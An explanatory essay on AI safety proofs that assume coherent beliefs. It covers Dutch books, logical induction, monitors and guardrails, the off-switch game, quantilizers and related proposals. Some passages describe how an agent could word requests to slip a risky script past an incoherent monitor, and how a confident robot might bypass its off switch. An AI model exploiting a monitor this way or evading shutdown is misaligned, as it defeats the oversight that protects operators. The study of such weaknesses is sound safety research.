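# AI safety guarantees that assume coherent beliefs

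## What are coherent beliefs, and how can a safety guarantee depend on them?

Some proposals for making artificial intelligence safe come with a safety guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system will not cause some harm, or will cause it only with a small probability. The proof depends on premises about how the system works. Many of these proofs assume that the system, or a second system that watches over it, has coherent beliefs, meaning that its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

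Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. A monitor estimates the probability that each action the agent proposes will cause serious damage, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above 1%. The agent proposes a script that deletes old files. An engineer asks the monitor how likely the script is to cause serious damage, and the estimate is 0.8%, so the script may run. The engineer then lists the five ways the script could cause serious damage, no two of which can happen together, and asks about each. The estimates are 0.7%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.3%, which add up to 2.5%, so the guardrail blocks the script. Whether the same script runs therefore depends on how the question is worded.

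This monitor is imaginary, but real systems give similar answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Li, He and Li tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When they asked about the labels one at a time, Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. People do something similar. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people judge an event to be more probable when its description spells out the event's parts.

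### The laws of probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the axioms that credences should obey. No credence is negative. A statement that holds in every possible case, such as "the script does damage or it does not", has credence 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

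The monitor breaks the rule about sums because it gives five mutually exclusive ways to do damage a total probability of 2.5%, but gives damage overall only 0.8%. If the five tended to happen together instead, 0.8% would be acceptable, since it is no smaller than the probability of the most likely one. We can't show that a set of credences is contradictory without knowing how the statements are related.

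A set of credences is coherent if one probability distribution could produce all of them. Strictly, this requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. The same script can illustrate all the other notions that safety proofs use, this time with a monitor whose credences are coherent.

The danger of the script depends on the company's backup. The monitor has a credence of 0.2 that the backup is out of date, and a credence of 0.004 that the backup is out of date *and* the script does damage. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B:

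P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

So the probability of damage, given an outdated backup, is 0.004 / 0.2, or 2%. Let the probability given a current backup be 0.5%.

An expected value is an average of possible values, each weighted by its probability. The monitor's overall probability of damage is 0.8%, so if damage would cost $50,000, the expected cost of running the script is 0.008 × $50,000 = $400.

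The law of total expectation gives the same figure by dividing the problem into cases. If the backup is outdated, the expected cost is 2% of $50,000, or $1,000. If it is current, the expected cost is $250. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $250 = $400. Proofs about rational agents use this law constantly, because it lets the author solve each case separately and add up the results. An incoherent reasoner can get different answers from the two methods. The monitor in the opening case would put the expected cost at $400 when asked about the whole and at $1,250 when asked about the parts. It is also hard to give up the law alone because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* point out, its version for credences is equivalent to the formula for conditional probability, given the axioms.

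Bayesian updating means using conditional probability to learn from evidence. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Suppose the monitor's prior that the backup is out of date is 0.2, and the server log shows a warning 80% of the time when the backup is out of date and 5% of the time when it is current. The probability of an outdated backup and a warning is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of a current backup and a warning is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The total probability of a warning is therefore 0.20, so on seeing one the monitor should raise its credence in an outdated backup from 0.2 to 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. If the warning is relevant to damage only through the state of the backup, the monitor's credence in damage changes too.

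| What the log shows | Probability of this | Credence in an outdated backup | Credence in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7% |
| No warning | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.575% |
| Weighted average | | 0.2 | 0.8% |

The bottom row illustrates the martingale property: the average of one's expected future credences equals one's present credence. The monitor's credence may well rise to 1.7%, but if the monitor expected it to rise on average, it should already have raised it. A monitor violates this property if its credence is 0.8% now but would rise to 1.7% if the log contained a warning and to 1.2% if it didn't. This monitor would let the script through now but block it after reading the log, whatever the log contained, so an agent tasked with running the script could get it through by asking before then.

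He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write the martingale property as E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p, where b is the prior credence and Δb the change that follows, and they use it to test language models. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a model that answers the same question repeatedly, with its own earlier answers as the only new input, and requires that the model's belief not drift systematically as the answers accumulate. In all such tests, predictable updates on real questions can come from a poor prior as well as from incoherent updating. The average in the definition uses the agent's own credences, so an outsider who knows more can often predict which way the agent will move. For example, a coherent forecaster who starts out 90% sure of claims that prove true 60% of the time will grow less sure, on average, as the results come in.

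### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, links credences to prices. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a statement should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in one outcome and 0.5 in another, and exactly one of them will happen. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if that outcome happens. The agent considers 60 cents and 50 cents fair prices, so it pays $1.10 for both tickets and gets back $1, losing 10 cents whichever outcome happens. If its credences were 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

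De Finetti's theorem makes the connection exact. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it, the credences in a finite collection of events can be extended to a probability measure if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. One half is easy to see. If a single distribution produces all the prices, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, so any combination of them does too, and a combination that averages zero cannot lose in every outcome. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half to Lehman and to Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.)

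Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the theorem to measure how incoherent models' probabilities are. They asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next, and 0.8167 to a return in either. At those prices, buying a $1 bet on each of the first two and selling a $1 bet on the third guarantees a little over 3 cents on $3 of stakes, or 1.1 cents per dollar.

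The same calculation works for the monitor. A bettor buys the ticket on "damage" for 0.8 cents, sells the five tickets on the separate ways it could happen for 2.5 cents, and keeps 1.7 cents in every outcome. The six tickets have one-dollar stakes, so the profit is 0.28 cents per dollar. The most coherent of the fifteen models averaged 0.21 cents per dollar. A contradiction that seems negligible in money can still move an estimate across a 1% limit.

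People disagree about how much a Dutch book proves. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet, and it would be sure to gain if the bookmaker reversed every bet. A Dutch book is therefore better read as evidence that the agent's credences contradict one another than as a prediction that it will lose money. But a guardrail has to act on whichever probability it receives, so an agent that can choose how to phrase its request can exploit those contradictions as a bookmaker would.

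### Coherence without accuracy

The axioms require credences to be consistent with one another but put almost no limit on how inaccurate they can be. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent and certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. A monitor can likewise be coherent while certain of a false story in which backups never fail and no script does damage. It gives 0% to damage overall and 0% to each of the five ways it could happen, so no bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss, yet it lets everything through. Andrews makes the same point about AI models in general, which could satisfy every axiom of rational choice with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function.

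Coherence and accuracy are still related, because for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out. Error here is the squared distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), summed over the credences. Credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two exclusive and exhaustive outcomes then have a total error of 0.41 if the first happens and 0.61 if the second does. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have errors of 0.405 and 0.605, slightly better in both cases. This shows only that *some* coherent set beats the incoherent one. The forecaster with the 150% story is also coherent, and will usually do far worse than either set. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, is a third property.

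### What a false premise does to a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme for AI with built-in guarantees. It defines a quantitative safety guarantee using a safety specification, a verifier that checks the system against it, and a world model that describes the system's surroundings. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a proof connects a system with a model of it, but no proof connects that model with the world. Coherence is usually an assumption of the model. A mathematician who writes P for the agent's credences assumes that a single probability distribution lies behind all of them, which has to be checked by measurement.

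If the assumption of coherent beliefs is false, the proof no longer applies, but harm won't necessarily occur. Similarly, every number divisible by 4 is even, but a number that isn't divisible by 4 can be even, like 6, or odd, like 7.

When a safety guarantee's assumptions fail, its conclusion sometimes still holds. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that a particular cautious estimate of the probability of harm, given enough data, never falls below the true probability. The proof assumed, among other things, that observations are independent and that the candidate theories all differ from one another. The researchers then tested a guardrail based on this result in a simulated game where neither assumption held. Few games ended in harm, but the guardrail was very conservative and the agent earned little. In *The Off-Switch Game*,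 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that a robot serving a human never does better by bypassing her off switch if she decides rationally. This result did not always hold when they let the human make mistakes. A robot unsure of her wishes still deferred to her if she was fairly reliable, but a confident robot could do better by acting on its own if she was error-prone.

To show a danger, then, someone has to give a case in which the premise fails and the harm follows. The monitor's contradictory answers alone don't show that. If the script's true chance of doing damage is 0.5%, the guardrail was right to let it run, even though no theorem about coherent monitors justifies the decision.

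### Where coherence enters

A safety proof can assume coherence in the credences an agent acts on, in a monitor's estimates, or in the agent's model of the people it serves.

The robot in the off-switch game acts on its credences about how much an action is worth to the human. The proof compares acting immediately with waiting for her decision. It separates the cases where the action helps her from those where it hurts her, then combines them using the law of total expectation. If the robot's credences conflict, the same option can have two different expected values depending on how the robot calculates it, and then the comparison has no single answer.

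If a guardrail uses only a monitor's probabilities, the acting agent's credences need not be coherent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that could serve as this monitor. The predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, though the paper acknowledges that a neural network's quick estimates may be incoherent. Tests of stated probabilities bear directly on such proposals, because the guardrail compares the stated probability with its limit. The same tests are weaker evidence about an acting agent, because the probability it gives when asked may differ from whatever guides its actions.

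The premise can also concern the people an agent models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is approximately rational, so that the robot can treat her choice as evidence of what she wants. But *Support Theory* describes how people's judgments of an event's probability change with the way the event is worded. A robot that overlooks this may mistake an effect of wording for a preference, even if its own credences are perfectly coherent.

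## Which alignment proposals assume coherent beliefs?

A brief search found no published survey of the assumptions behind alignment proofs. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists problems and proposed designs, and mentions in passing that probability theory assumes logical omniscience. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) invites other researchers to work out which models of an agent permit guarantees, and under which assumptions.

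Of twelve hand-picked proposals, seven have a grade for how much coherence their proofs assume. Five of these assume that somebody's credences are exactly coherent, one assumes only coherent preferences (preferences that a single numerical scale of value could represent), and one assumes neither. Because the sample was hand-picked, these counts don't describe the field as a whole.

### Proofs about what an agent believes

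An assistance game models a robot that serves a human whose wishes it doesn't fully know. In the best-known example, the off-switch game, the robot needs coherent credences to compare acting with waiting. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) relies more heavily on coherence. Designers cannot list every possible disaster in advance, so the paper defines an agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it.

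The agent has a prior over a large set of world models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. It updates on everything it observes. Before acting, it ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they hold more than a fraction β of the total, say 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward in any of these models, and chooses the plan for which this is highest. The agent can also ask a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, to choose an action for it. It asks often at first, and the probability that it asks falls towards zero as it learns.

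Under the main safety theorem, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause a given unprecedented event is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. Here w is the agent's prior for a model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 keeps the agent's chance of causing the event first to 1% or less. The designers don't have to define the event, but it must be simple enough, roughly speaking, for the agent's world models to detect.

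Until the event happens, the bleak model and the true model make identical predictions, so Bayesian updating leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The chance that the true model's weight ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. Cohen and Hutter derive this bound from a martingale property of one divided by that weight, with the average taken over the true probabilities instead of the agent's own. The bleak model therefore probably keeps some weight too, and if β is high enough, the agent always consults it. That model assigns no value to causing the event, so the agent does something else, or hands over to the mentor if every option looks worthless.

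Both steps of the proof need exact updating. Suppose an agent only approximates Bayes' rule, and the bleak model loses 1% of its weight relative to the true model's at every update. After 1,000 updates, the ratio is about 0.004% of what it was, and the bleak model may have dropped out of the set that the agent consults. If so, the proof fails, and no theorem guarantees that the agent will be cautious, although it might still be if other bleak models survive.

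Cohen and Hutter concede that exact updating is intractable in general, but they expect their agent to benefit when researchers find good approximations to Bayesian reasoning. Bengio and colleagues use a variant of the same argument for a guardrail that blocks actions based on a cautious estimate of harm, so the guardrail has to be coherent instead of the agent.

### When the human has to be coherent too

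Another approach treats alignment as reaching agreement through conversation. Robert Aumann showed that two Bayesians with the same prior must agree once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extends this idea to people and AI systems that start with different priors. They exchange estimates of some quantity, such as how well an outcome meets the person's wishes, until the estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

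Suppose a person tells an AI that a proposed server upgrade scores 0.7. The AI rules out every possible state of the world in which the person would have given a different number. It then replies with its own estimate, and the person reasons in the same way. Each surprising message rules out some states, until a single prior could have produced both sets of beliefs. From then on the two can reason as Aumann's agents do. For one person, one AI and one task with D possible states, the number of messages needed grows no faster than D + 1/(ε²δ²). But D can be very large, since fifty independent yes-or-no facts about the servers give more than a quadrillion states.

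Coherence matters when the AI interprets the person's message. An answer of 0.7 rules out the right states only if the person's prior and knowledge determine that number. Tversky and Koehler's work suggests that the person might have answered 0.6 if the question had been worded differently, in which case the AI may rule out the true state of the world.

Nayebi accepts that people are not Bayesian and presents the model as a best case, arguing that if ideal agents are slow to agree, real ones will be no faster. This is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow. An AI that dropped its own estimate and repeated whatever the person had just said would agree after one message, without having coherent beliefs. It would also share nothing it knew, which is a reason to doubt that agreement alone is what people want from an AI.

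A second theorem relaxes the assumption to cover agents with limited computing power, and a corollary applies it to agents whose conversations are statistically hard to tell apart from those of ideal Bayesians. The bound on the time required becomes enormous. In Nayebi's example with two agents, one task, a shared prior and tolerances of one half, the bound on the number of basic operations has about 26 billion digits. However, the example has only one possible state of the world, so the agents have nothing to be uncertain about. The figure shows how loose the bound is, but gives little indication of how long approximately coherent agents would need.

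### Coherence in a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the probability distribution in a world model outside the AI, and a verifier checks the AI's behaviour against that model. The framework doesn't prescribe how developers produce the AI, so a network full of contradictory beliefs could qualify if the verifier can show that its behaviour meets the specification.

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A model of the company's servers might include one distribution in which a script has a 0.5% chance of doing damage and another in which the chance is 2%. A cautious verifier would check the script against both. Each distribution is coherent by definition, so its coherence doesn't depend on a network giving consistent answers.

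Some parts of a world model don't need probabilities. The paper suggests describing people by a list of things they might do, without estimating how likely each is, and requiring the specification to hold for every action on the list. Its scale of world models runs from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data and the system, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed.

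The paper also gives a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps.

The coherence of a trained network can become relevant again in two ways. First, engineers may have to learn the world model from data, because some environments are too complicated to describe by hand. Bayesian inference over candidate models would work in theory, but the exact calculation is usually intractable, so in practice a network would approximate it. The approximation should improve with more training. Second, the specification may refer to the AI's beliefs. Developers might require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and the paper warns that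 this needs a reliable method of extracting beliefs from an AI. If the probability the chatbot assigns to harm depends on how the question is worded, it may be unclear what such a method should return.

### Guarantees that use no credences

Some proofs avoid relying on beliefs by limiting how far an AI can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers are an example. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post announcing Taylor's work, gives the motivating example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash. An AI that searches for the most profitable action may find one nobody would have considered. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people take in the same position, and picks at random from the best fraction q of it.

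The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives each action above the cut-off its base probability divided by q. Actions exactly at the cut-off get no more than that, and the rest get zero. If P(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q for every action a.

Let c(a) be the non-negative harm that action a does. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one in 10,000 of the engineers' scripts does serious damage, a quantilizer that picks from their best 1% does serious damage at most one time in 100.

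The AI's estimates of how good each action is don't appear in this calculation. They determine which actions count as the best 1%, but the bound on harm is the same for any ranking, including one based on contradictory estimates. The AI only has to settle on a score for each action before it draws one. Incoherence can therefore make a quantilizer less useful without weakening the bound. The proof uses a probability distribution, P, but P describes how often actions come from some source and isn't a set of beliefs.

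The bound is only as good as that source, and it weakens quickly when the AI makes many separate choices. After ten choices at q = 1%, a dangerous sequence of actions could be 100¹⁰ times as likely as it would be if the engineers were choosing. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the AI then needs a trustworthy source of whole plans.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) reach a guarantee by designing incentives. At each step, an AI chooses to act or ask, and a person simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The person can replace the AI's action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Each player has a reward function, and a policy's value to a player is that player's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

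The theorem requires the game to have a potential, a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. The person's value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on what the AI does. The theorem also requires that this remainder not fall when the AI switches from asking to acting, which rules out a person who benefits from being asked for its own sake. Suppose the AI makes that switch at some point and its own value doesn't fall. Its value changes by the same amount as Φ, so Φ doesn't fall either. The person's value changes by the sum of the changes in Φ and the remainder, and neither change is negative, so the AI's extra autonomy can't have harmed the person.

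Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, but the result is then close to trivial. If each player's reward differs from a common one by up to κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is weak for patient players, whose γ is close to 1. For example, if γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.01, the person could lose up to 4, which is 400 times κ.

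The theorem computes expected values from the game's real probabilities, so it doesn't use any player's credences. It does need a numerical reward for each player, so it assumes coherent preferences. Because it leaves out credences, the theorem covers only a switch that really does leave the AI no worse off, and an AI with mistaken beliefs might stop asking when it shouldn't. Overman and Bayati leave this problem to training. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the players learned by trial and error, and the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Overman and Bayati also trained language models on tasks that involve tools such as email and smart locks, but a second language model played the human in those tasks.

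### The count

"Exact" in this table means that the published proof assumes exact coherence, and a weaker assumption might turn out to be enough.

| Proposal | What the proof guarantees | Whose beliefs must be coherent | How strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games (the off-switch game) | The robot never does better by bypassing its off switch | The robot's, and the human must decide rationally | Exact |
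| Bayesian oracle guardrail | The true probability of harm is no higher than a cautious estimate | The monitor's | Exact |
| Pessimistic agents | The agent probably never causes an unprecedented event | The agent's | Exact |
| Agreement between human and AI | Their estimates probably end up close together | Both parties' | Exact, or approximate with a far worse time bound |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets its specification, relative to a world model | The world model's | Exact within each distribution |
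| Oversight Game | Autonomy that benefits the AI doesn't harm the human | Nobody's | Coherent preferences only |
| Quantilizers | Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a base distribution | Nobody's | None |

The other five proposals are not graded here. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's payoffs so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. Incomplete preferences leave an agent with no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's plan for a predictor without goals of its own. In prover-estimator debate, one model argues for an answer and another assigns probabilities to the steps of the argument. Lexicographic safety values rank safety above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of control. Between five and ten of the twelve proposals assume exact coherence, depending on how these five are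 graded.

Developers mostly work without such theorems. They train a model on human feedback or towards a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and then test the result. Nayebi points out that general guarantees are hard to obtain for training on human feedback. Without a theorem, these methods have no premise about coherence that could be false, but their test results are informative only if the test cases resemble what the model will encounter in use. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

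Proposals with stronger guarantees tend to assume stricter coherence, but not always. The theorem about pessimistic agents covers an agent's whole lifetime in an unfamiliar world and requires exact Bayesian updating. The bound for quantilizers requires no coherence, but it only compares them with a source of actions that people already trust. Guaranteed safe AI is an exception, because a proof that a system is safe in every possible world would be stronger than any other guarantee in the table and would not depend on anyone's credences.

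A better predictor of the grade is how the proof deals with facts nobody knows in advance. A pessimistic agent has to work them out for itself, so its safety depends on how it updates its beliefs. A quantilizer relies on the record of the people it imitates, and a verified system relies on a model that experts can inspect. In the last two cases the AI's coherence matters less, but somebody has to make sure that the people were careful or that the model is accurate.

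## Can a reasoner with limited computing power be coherent?

Five of the graded proposals assume that somebody's credences are exactly coherent. No real reasoner can meet that standard on every question, because full coherence requires logical omniscience, and a reasoner with limited computing power can't work out every consequence of what it knows.

Suppose the company that runs the servers signs its software updates. To let customers check the signatures, it publishes a 1,024-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can forge a signature. An engineer asks the monitor how likely it is that the 100th digit of the larger prime is a 7. The monitor hasn't factored the number and has no reason to favour any digit, so a sensible credence is about 0.1.

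A coherent agent can't give that answer. The published number determines its prime factors, so the digit follows from arithmetic alone. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, because every statement implies a theorem. Before doing any calculation, the agent must therefore be as sure of the 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and it must give the other nine digits a credence of 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues make the same argument about a digit of π in *Logical Induction* (2016).

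This is logical uncertainty, and observing more of the world doesn't remove it. Whether the company's backup is out of date is an empirical question, which the monitor can investigate by reading the log. But if the monitor has complete copies of a script and of every file the script will touch, whether the script deletes the customer database is a logical question. The monitor already has all the evidence and could in principle calculate the answer, given enough time. A guardrail that has to approve scripts faster than it can simulate them constantly faces this uncertainty.

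The monitor's ten credences of 0.1 add up to 1, so they are coherent if we count all ten digits as possible. But arithmetic connects the digit with countless other statements. For instance, the larger prime is also the published number's smallest divisor greater than that number's square root. A monitor that hasn't noticed this might give a credence of 0.1 to the digit being 7 when the prime is described one way, and 0.2 when it is described the other way. To rule out every such conflict, the monitor would have to know all the logical connections between the statements that anyone might ask about.

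The Dutch book argument sets the same impossible standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with noting that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. A bookmaker who has factored the number can buy a ticket on the correct digit from the monitor for 10 cents, knowing it will pay $1.

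### Two barriers to coherence

Suppose the monitor tries to check that a list of its own credences is coherent before anyone relies on them. A probability distribution over 100 yes-or-no statements may have to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the list is coherent, some distribution that uses at most 101 of those combinations produces the same credences, so a short demonstration always exists, but finding the right combinations is hard. When every credence is 1, the list is coherent if and only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Proposed solutions are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is also NP-complete.

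This barrier concerns the worst case, and many lists are easy to check. Checking the monitor's list of five ways a script could do damage took only one sum, because no two of them could happen together.

The other barrier would remain even with unlimited time. No computer program can assign coherent credences to all the sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem a credence of 1. If one could, a second program could go through the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has a credence above zero in combination with everything kept so far. Coherence ensures that at least one of the two qualifies, and it keeps contradictions out by giving them a credence of 0. The second program would then answer every question in arithmetic without contradicting itself or the axioms, but Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser proved in the 1930s that no program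 can do this.

A computer with enough time can factor any number, so neither barrier makes the digit unknowable. But a general-purpose monitor can't make itself coherent about everything before it starts work.

### What to ask of a limited reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for credences about logical sentences. His definition describes the beliefs a reasoner might approach if it could think forever. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule about implications should apply only after a reasoner has proved the implication. This version of the rule permits a credence of 0.1 in the digit, but it also permits 0.9, because it doesn't specify what the credence should be before the proof.

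Good later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that a reasoner makes in limited time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, concludes that such estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. It notes that many attempts at a theory of limited reasoning nevertheless use ordinary probability to model the result of an unfinished calculation. A safety proof that represents a monitor's credences with a probability function P also assumes that they obey these laws.

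Researchers had no agreed solution, so they drew up lists of requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen. These include that a reasoner's method should be computable, that its credences should be approximately coherent at every stage, and that it should give about a 10% chance to a remote digit of π being 7 if it can't predict the digits. No method can satisfy the whole list, because it also includes Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner approach certainty in a general claim as it checks every instance. No computable method can do this while also becoming coherent in the limit.

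### Logical induction

Logical induction satisfies the first twelve of the seventeen requirements. Its inventors designed it to meet only two of them: the method must be computable, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that the other ten follow.

Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner publishes a credence for every sentence, proved or not. The credence sets the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. At a credence of 0.1, anyone may buy or sell the ticket for 10 cents.

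The traders are computer programs. On day n, each has to work out a trading strategy in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, which is the usual definition of an efficient program. The strategy may depend on all prices up to and including today's, but a small change in price must cause only a small change in the trade. Without this rule, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader could always profit by buying it at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other. If the trades change smoothly with the price, there is a price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it sells where it does nothing.

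A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to sentences that simple logic has not ruled out, given the sentences proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices, and such a reasoner is called a logical inductor.

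A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. Tickets on two sentences cost 20 cents and 30 cents, and the theorem prover has shown that at least one of the sentences is true. Ten tickets on each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed there, a trader could exploit the market by repeating the purchase every day, so a logical inductor must eventually correct them.

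The published algorithm achieves this by brute force. On day n, it combines the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders into a single fund. Each trader appears in the fund many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm divides the trades of trader k with budget b by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true, so the fund's total gain can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, its small share of the fund would still grow without limit, while the rest of the fund could lose at most $2. The fund would then eventually gain more than $1, which is a contradiction.

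### What a logical inductor learns

Every credence of a logical inductor approaches a limit, and the limits are coherent. If they weren't, the error would eventually stay above some fixed size, and a trader could profit from it every day. For the published number, this means the credence in the correct digit approaches 1 and the credences in the other nine approach 0.

A reasoner could achieve that much by waiting for proofs. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program writes one script a day, and every script provably leaves the customer database alone, although the proofs take longer and longer to find. From some day on, the inductor will always have more than 99% credence that the day's new script is harmless, and the same holds for any other threshold below 100%. It may reach this credence years before the theorem prover confirms that the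 script is harmless.

A logical inductor learns frequencies when there is no pattern to find. For example, its credences that remote digits of π are 7 approach 10%, provided that no efficient method, even one that can see the inductor's credences, picks out a set of those digits in which 7 is unusually common or rare. The inductor is also well calibrated in the sense that, among the sentences to which it gives about 80%, the fraction that are true approaches 80% if that fraction converges. The fraction may swing back and forth forever if the sentences come in ever larger batches, each all true or all false, and the inductor can then look badly calibrated for long stretches.

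Finally, a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. The difference between its current credence in a claim and the credence it expects to have later shrinks to zero, which is an approximate martingale property. If it learned that it would later give a claim more than 95% credence, it would give the claim at least about 95% now. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own credences, on which its later credences may be predictably wrong.

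### No deadline for coherence

All these properties hold in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as abysmal and leave it unspecified, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. Only the traders are required to be efficient, and the inductor has to simulate more and more of them.

"Logical Induction" also proves that no general formula can predict how long an inductor will take to become confident in a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence, the day by which its credence must pass 99% if it is a theorem, the day by which it must pass 99.9%, and so on. A mathematician could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's credence against these deadlines. A theorem's credence would meet every deadline, while any other sentence's credence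 would eventually miss one, because its limit is below 1. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

This rules out a single formula for all sentences. Someone might still find bounds for a narrow class of questions, such as those used in a particular guardrail. In 2020, *ARCHES* listed improvements that the theory still lacked, including estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

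An inductor's early credences can be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, A and B. On day 17 it gives 0.12 to "A and B" but 0.01 to B. The usual formula then makes the probability of A given B equal to 0.12 / 0.01, or 1,200%. Their definition prevents this by capping conditional probabilities at 1, but the two credences are still inconsistent.

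### A safety proof needs coherence today

Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already replace logically omniscient agents in theoretical models. In a safety proof, however, this substitution weakens the conclusion. If the proof requires an agent's credences to be coherent when it acts, and the inductor's credences are coherent only in the limit, the proof establishes nothing about any particular action.

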